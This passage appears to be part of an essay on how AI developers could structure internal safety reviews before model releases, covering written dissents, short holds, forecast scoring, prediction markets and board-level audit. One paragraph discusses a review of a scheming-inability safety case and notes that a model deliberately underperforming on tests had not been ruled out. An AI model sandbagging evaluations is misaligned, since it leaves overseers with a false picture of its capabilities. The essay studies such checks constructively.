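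*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case with a table of defeaters, some of them still open. One is that an AI might use strategies no human would, so comparing it with people could understate the risk. Another is that two claims rest on the same indirect method of testing instead of independent evaluations. According to the paper, an open defeater doesn't mean the case will fail. A reviewer with doubts could therefore be comfortable starting with the table, because she can add an entry without accusing a colleague of being wrong.

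A list of separate doubts may hide how they combine. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* therefore recommends counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case isn't good enough. One of its three counter-cases concerns DeepMind's use of tests to show that a model lacked certain dangerous abilities. The tests of whether the model understood its own situation were narrow, and the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested. DeepMind also hadn't ruled out that the model deliberately underperformed. Any one of these weaknesses might be tolerable, but together they are a reason not to rely on the tests.

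The main objection is that this procedure can become a formality. A team could fill its table with easy defeaters and answer every one. Copying objections from the private forms would make that harder, because the team defending the model would not choose those objections.

### An answer in writing

Each dissenter writes one page, and nobody else edits it. The Columbia shuttle engineers' reasons got lost as their concerns were passed up to senior managers, and a page in the dissenter's own words would guard against that. But we can't tell from accident reports how often a complete memo would have changed the decision. Directors may also skim twelve technical pages and miss the important one. A cover note could point them to it, as long as the original pages are attached.

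The executive can respond by changing something, ordering a test, or going ahead and explaining why. The case for requiring her to respond is mostly indirect. The Starliner engineers stopped speaking up when they thought it was pointless, and a reply might persuade people that speaking up is worthwhile. But NASA already required managers to record a decision on formal dissents, and its technical authorities still felt ignored.

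The most likely failure is a stock reply, such as "We considered this and judged the risk acceptable." To make that harder, the executive should have to name an event that would show the objection was right, such as outsiders breaking a particular safeguard within 90 days, so that anyone can check whether it happened.

### A short delay

A reviewer may hold the decision once, for up to five working days, if she names a test that staff can finish in that time and says which result would settle her objection. The hold must also cover internal use, or the company could start using the model while the test runs. The evidence for giving reviewers this power comes mainly from two NASA cases. Engineers on Starliner got more analysis after a formal intervention, whereas engineers on Columbia never got the images they had requested.

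It might seem safer to require two reviewers to agree to a hold. Suppose that each of the twelve independently wants to hold 2% of sound releases. If one reviewer is enough, the chance that someone holds a sound release is:

1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 22%

If two people must agree, the chance falls to about 2%. But that rule would also prevent a hold when only one person saw a safeguard fail. Requiring anyone who asks for a hold to name a test filters out vague objections while still letting one person get a hold.

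Some serious worries, such as whether a model will behave differently after months of use, can't be tested in five days. Reviewers would have to send those to the executive as written dissents. Reviewers could also stop using the power to call a hold, because whoever uses it delays all her colleagues. If a year passes without a hold, the company should find out whether its models were sound or reviewers were reluctant to call one.

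### Keeping score

Over time, comparing forecasts with outcomes could show whose judgment deserves more weight. The Brier score, a common measure, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a safeguard breaks, a reviewer who gave that a 40% chance scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, and a colleague who gave it 2% scores 0.96. If the safeguard holds, they score 0.16 and 0.0004.

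Scoring reviewers' forecasts works badly for rare disasters. If the true chance of a disaster is 5% per release, the chance of none in twenty releases is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If none occurs, a reviewer who said 1% each time will score better than one who correctly said 5%. Reviewers should therefore forecast more frequent events, such as whether outsiders will break a safeguard or find a capability that the company's tests missed.

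A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. If the company fixes the safeguard in response, the safeguard doesn't break, and the person who raised the alarm looks wrong. The forecasts should therefore apply only if the company releases the model without relevant changes, and the company should cancel them otherwise.

Participants in the urn experiments who earned money for their own correct guesses often copied others. Scoring only the first private forecasts avoids this, because nobody has yet seen what the others wrote. The executive should make forecasts too, so that the reviewers aren't the only ones who risk a bad record. There is no direct evidence that scoring improves safety reviews, and collecting enough outcomes to learn anything could take years.

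### Betting on a safeguard

Prediction markets also reward accurate forecasts. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 10 cents implies a 10% chance. An evaluator who thinks a safeguard has a 40% chance of breaking could buy at 10 cents and expect to gain 30 cents per contract. Her trades would raise the price without her having to argue with anyone.

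Sunstein (2006) argues in *Deliberating Groups versus Prediction Markets (or Hayek's Challenge to Habermas)* that prediction markets give people a strong incentive to reveal what they privately know. He had already suggested that companies run them internally to complement deliberation or even replace it. In a trial at Hewlett-Packard, the markets predicted sales more accurately than the official forecast in six of eight cases.

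*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) examines internal markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries. Ford's sales markets had a 25% lower average squared error than its expert forecasts, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance at the 10% level (p = 0.104). Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive, and traders gave its plan poor odds. A company leader joked that he was outraged by the lack of "brown-nosing", and Google changed the plan and met the goal that quarter. However, the six failures had given the leaders good reason to suspect a problem without the market.

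The same study found two problems that would be worse in a safety review. Google employees who worked on a project, or had friends who did, tended to bet on its success. Google also kept some secret projects out of its markets because all employees could trade. An AI developer would have to exclude most of its staff from a market on a dangerous capability, leaving few people to trade.

Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021), in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, advised an AI lending company against internal prediction markets in most cases. They found that companies usually drop the markets after a trial, that useful questions are hard to write and that markets can disrupt working relationships. They also cite a review which found that experimental markets absorb public information much better than private information, a serious weakness if the aim is to find out what one evaluator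 knows.

Even an accurate market may not influence anyone. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, the most popular use of a later Google market seemed to be working out when staff would have to return to the office. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026), an essay by the person who created that market, finds that public markets help people monitor known risks but not detect new ones, because a story must already be big before it attracts enough traders.

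Betting on safety also gives anyone who would profit from a safeguard breaking a reason not to help fix it. Employees might use confidential results to trade outside the company, too. Parisi, in *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets*, mentions allegations that staff at KPMG and Google profited from inside information on public sites.

Empiricrafting's *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, the closest proposal for AI developers, suggests that they help fund markets on the technology's effects. Such markets might inform governments, but traders outside a company can't take into account a test result they have never heard of. For a group of twelve, scored private forecasts seem better than a market because they are cheaper and come with reasons.

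### An auditor who reports to the board

Someone has to manage the anonymous forms and check that nobody edits the dissents. If that person reports to the executive whose decision is under review, staff have little reason to trust the process.

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes a team independent of senior management that reports directly to the board. Executives would still tell the board how risky a model is, and the auditors would advise it on how far to trust that assessment, for instance by pointing out flaws in the method. They could attend meetings, interview staff, challenge biased readings of test results and act as a contact for whistleblowers. Schuett notes that part-time directors otherwise depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear.

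When he wrote, no frontier developer seemed to have such a team. In other industries, studies have linked internal audit to stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. Those links may exist partly because well-run companies are more likely to invest in auditing. Fraud is also easier to define than an unsafe model.

Schuett acknowledges that audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture the auditors informally, and that few people know both auditing and frontier AI. An auditor who doesn't understand a test can confirm that a dissent reached the board but can't judge whether the executive's answer to it makes sense.

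*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists. It distinguishes audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance, such as who can stop a release. Governance audits are the cheapest and stay valid longest, while model audits go out of date quickly. The paper cites an estimate that major releases come about every 110 days, so three could come before an annual audit. An annual audit would therefore suit the review procedure better than individual models.

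### The same question, with and without names

The auditor can measure how much reviewers withhold by asking them the same question twice, once with their names attached and once anonymously. The question might be "Should the company delay this release for more testing?" Half the group gives the named answer first and the other half gives the anonymous answer first, in case people repeat their earlier answer to be consistent.

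If 1 of the 12 reviewers objected by name and 5 objected anonymously, then at least 4 objected anonymously but not by name, since the same people answered both times. The executive who saw only the named answers would think the group was nearly unanimous.

The gap doesn't prove that those four were afraid. They may have changed their minds between the two answers, or objected more casually because nobody would ask them to defend it. If exactly four people changed their answers for reasons unrelated to anonymity, and each was equally likely to move either way, the chance that all four would move towards objecting is:

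(1/2)⁴ ≈ 6%

More people may have changed their answers. If the person who objected by name did not object anonymously, five people moved towards objecting and one moved away from it. The chance of at least five of six moving towards objecting is 7/64, or about 11%. The auditor can't tell which happened without matching the answers to names, which would destroy the anonymity. Neither figure is strong evidence that anonymity caused the gap.

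Repeating the comparison would help. If ten reviews produced no ties, and anonymous objections outnumbered named ones in nine of them, chance alone would produce a result at least that lopsided only about 1% of the time. That figure assumes the reviews are independent, which is doubtful if the same twelve people take part in all of them.

A gap also doesn't show that the objectors are right, since they may all have read the same misleading log. The form should therefore ask for reasons, because five objections that cite different failed tests deserve more attention than five that cite the same one.

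The absence of a gap between the first and second answers does not prove that everyone is candid, because some reviewers may not believe that the second answer is anonymous. The auditor with the best chance of earning their trust is one who is outside the chain of command and never tries to find out who the extra objectors were.

### What the false alarms cost

Suppose that 10% of proposed releases have a serious fault. The company's current review catches 40% of the faulty releases and wrongly holds back 5% of the sound ones. The new procedure catches 70% of the faulty releases and wrongly holds back 15% of the sound ones. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

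| Per 100 proposed releases | Current review | New procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty releases caught, out of 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Sound releases held, out of 90 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Total holds | 8.5 | 20.5 |
| Share of holds that are justified | 47% | 34% |

The procedure catches three more faults and causes nine more needless holds, so it is worth using if a missed fault costs more than three needless holds. If a week's delay loses Anthropic about $65 million, as guessed earlier, three week-long holds would cost $195 million. Holding a faulty release also takes time. If that costs as much as a needless hold, the company pays for twelve extra holds to catch three faults, and a missed fault would have to cost more than four holds to justify the procedure.

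The answer depends heavily on how common serious faults are. If only 1% of releases had one, the procedure would catch 0.3 more faults per 100 releases and cause 9.9 more needless holds. It would then be worthwhile only if a missed fault did more harm than 33 needless holds. That could be true of a fault that might kill people, but not of one that would only embarrass the company.

Executives will notice that two out of three holds uncover no problem, and may start to treat them as a formality. Telling them in advance to expect this might help, and making each hold less disruptive would help more.

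### Faults nobody has looked for

*Safety Cases* (2024) concedes that a red team is unlikely to consider every way a model could cause a disaster. Users can make a model more capable by connecting it to other software, known as scaffolding, and red teams probably won't find the best scaffolding for a given task. If none of the twelve reviewers has thought of a particular combination of model and scaffolding, it won't appear on their private forms.

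The procedure also cannot make an executive agree with the dissenters. She can read every dissent, answer it carefully, wait five days for the test and release the model anyway. She may be right, since most objections in the example are mistaken. If she is wrong, only someone with authority over her can stop the release. If the board has that authority, the dissents and her answers give the directors a basis for using it.
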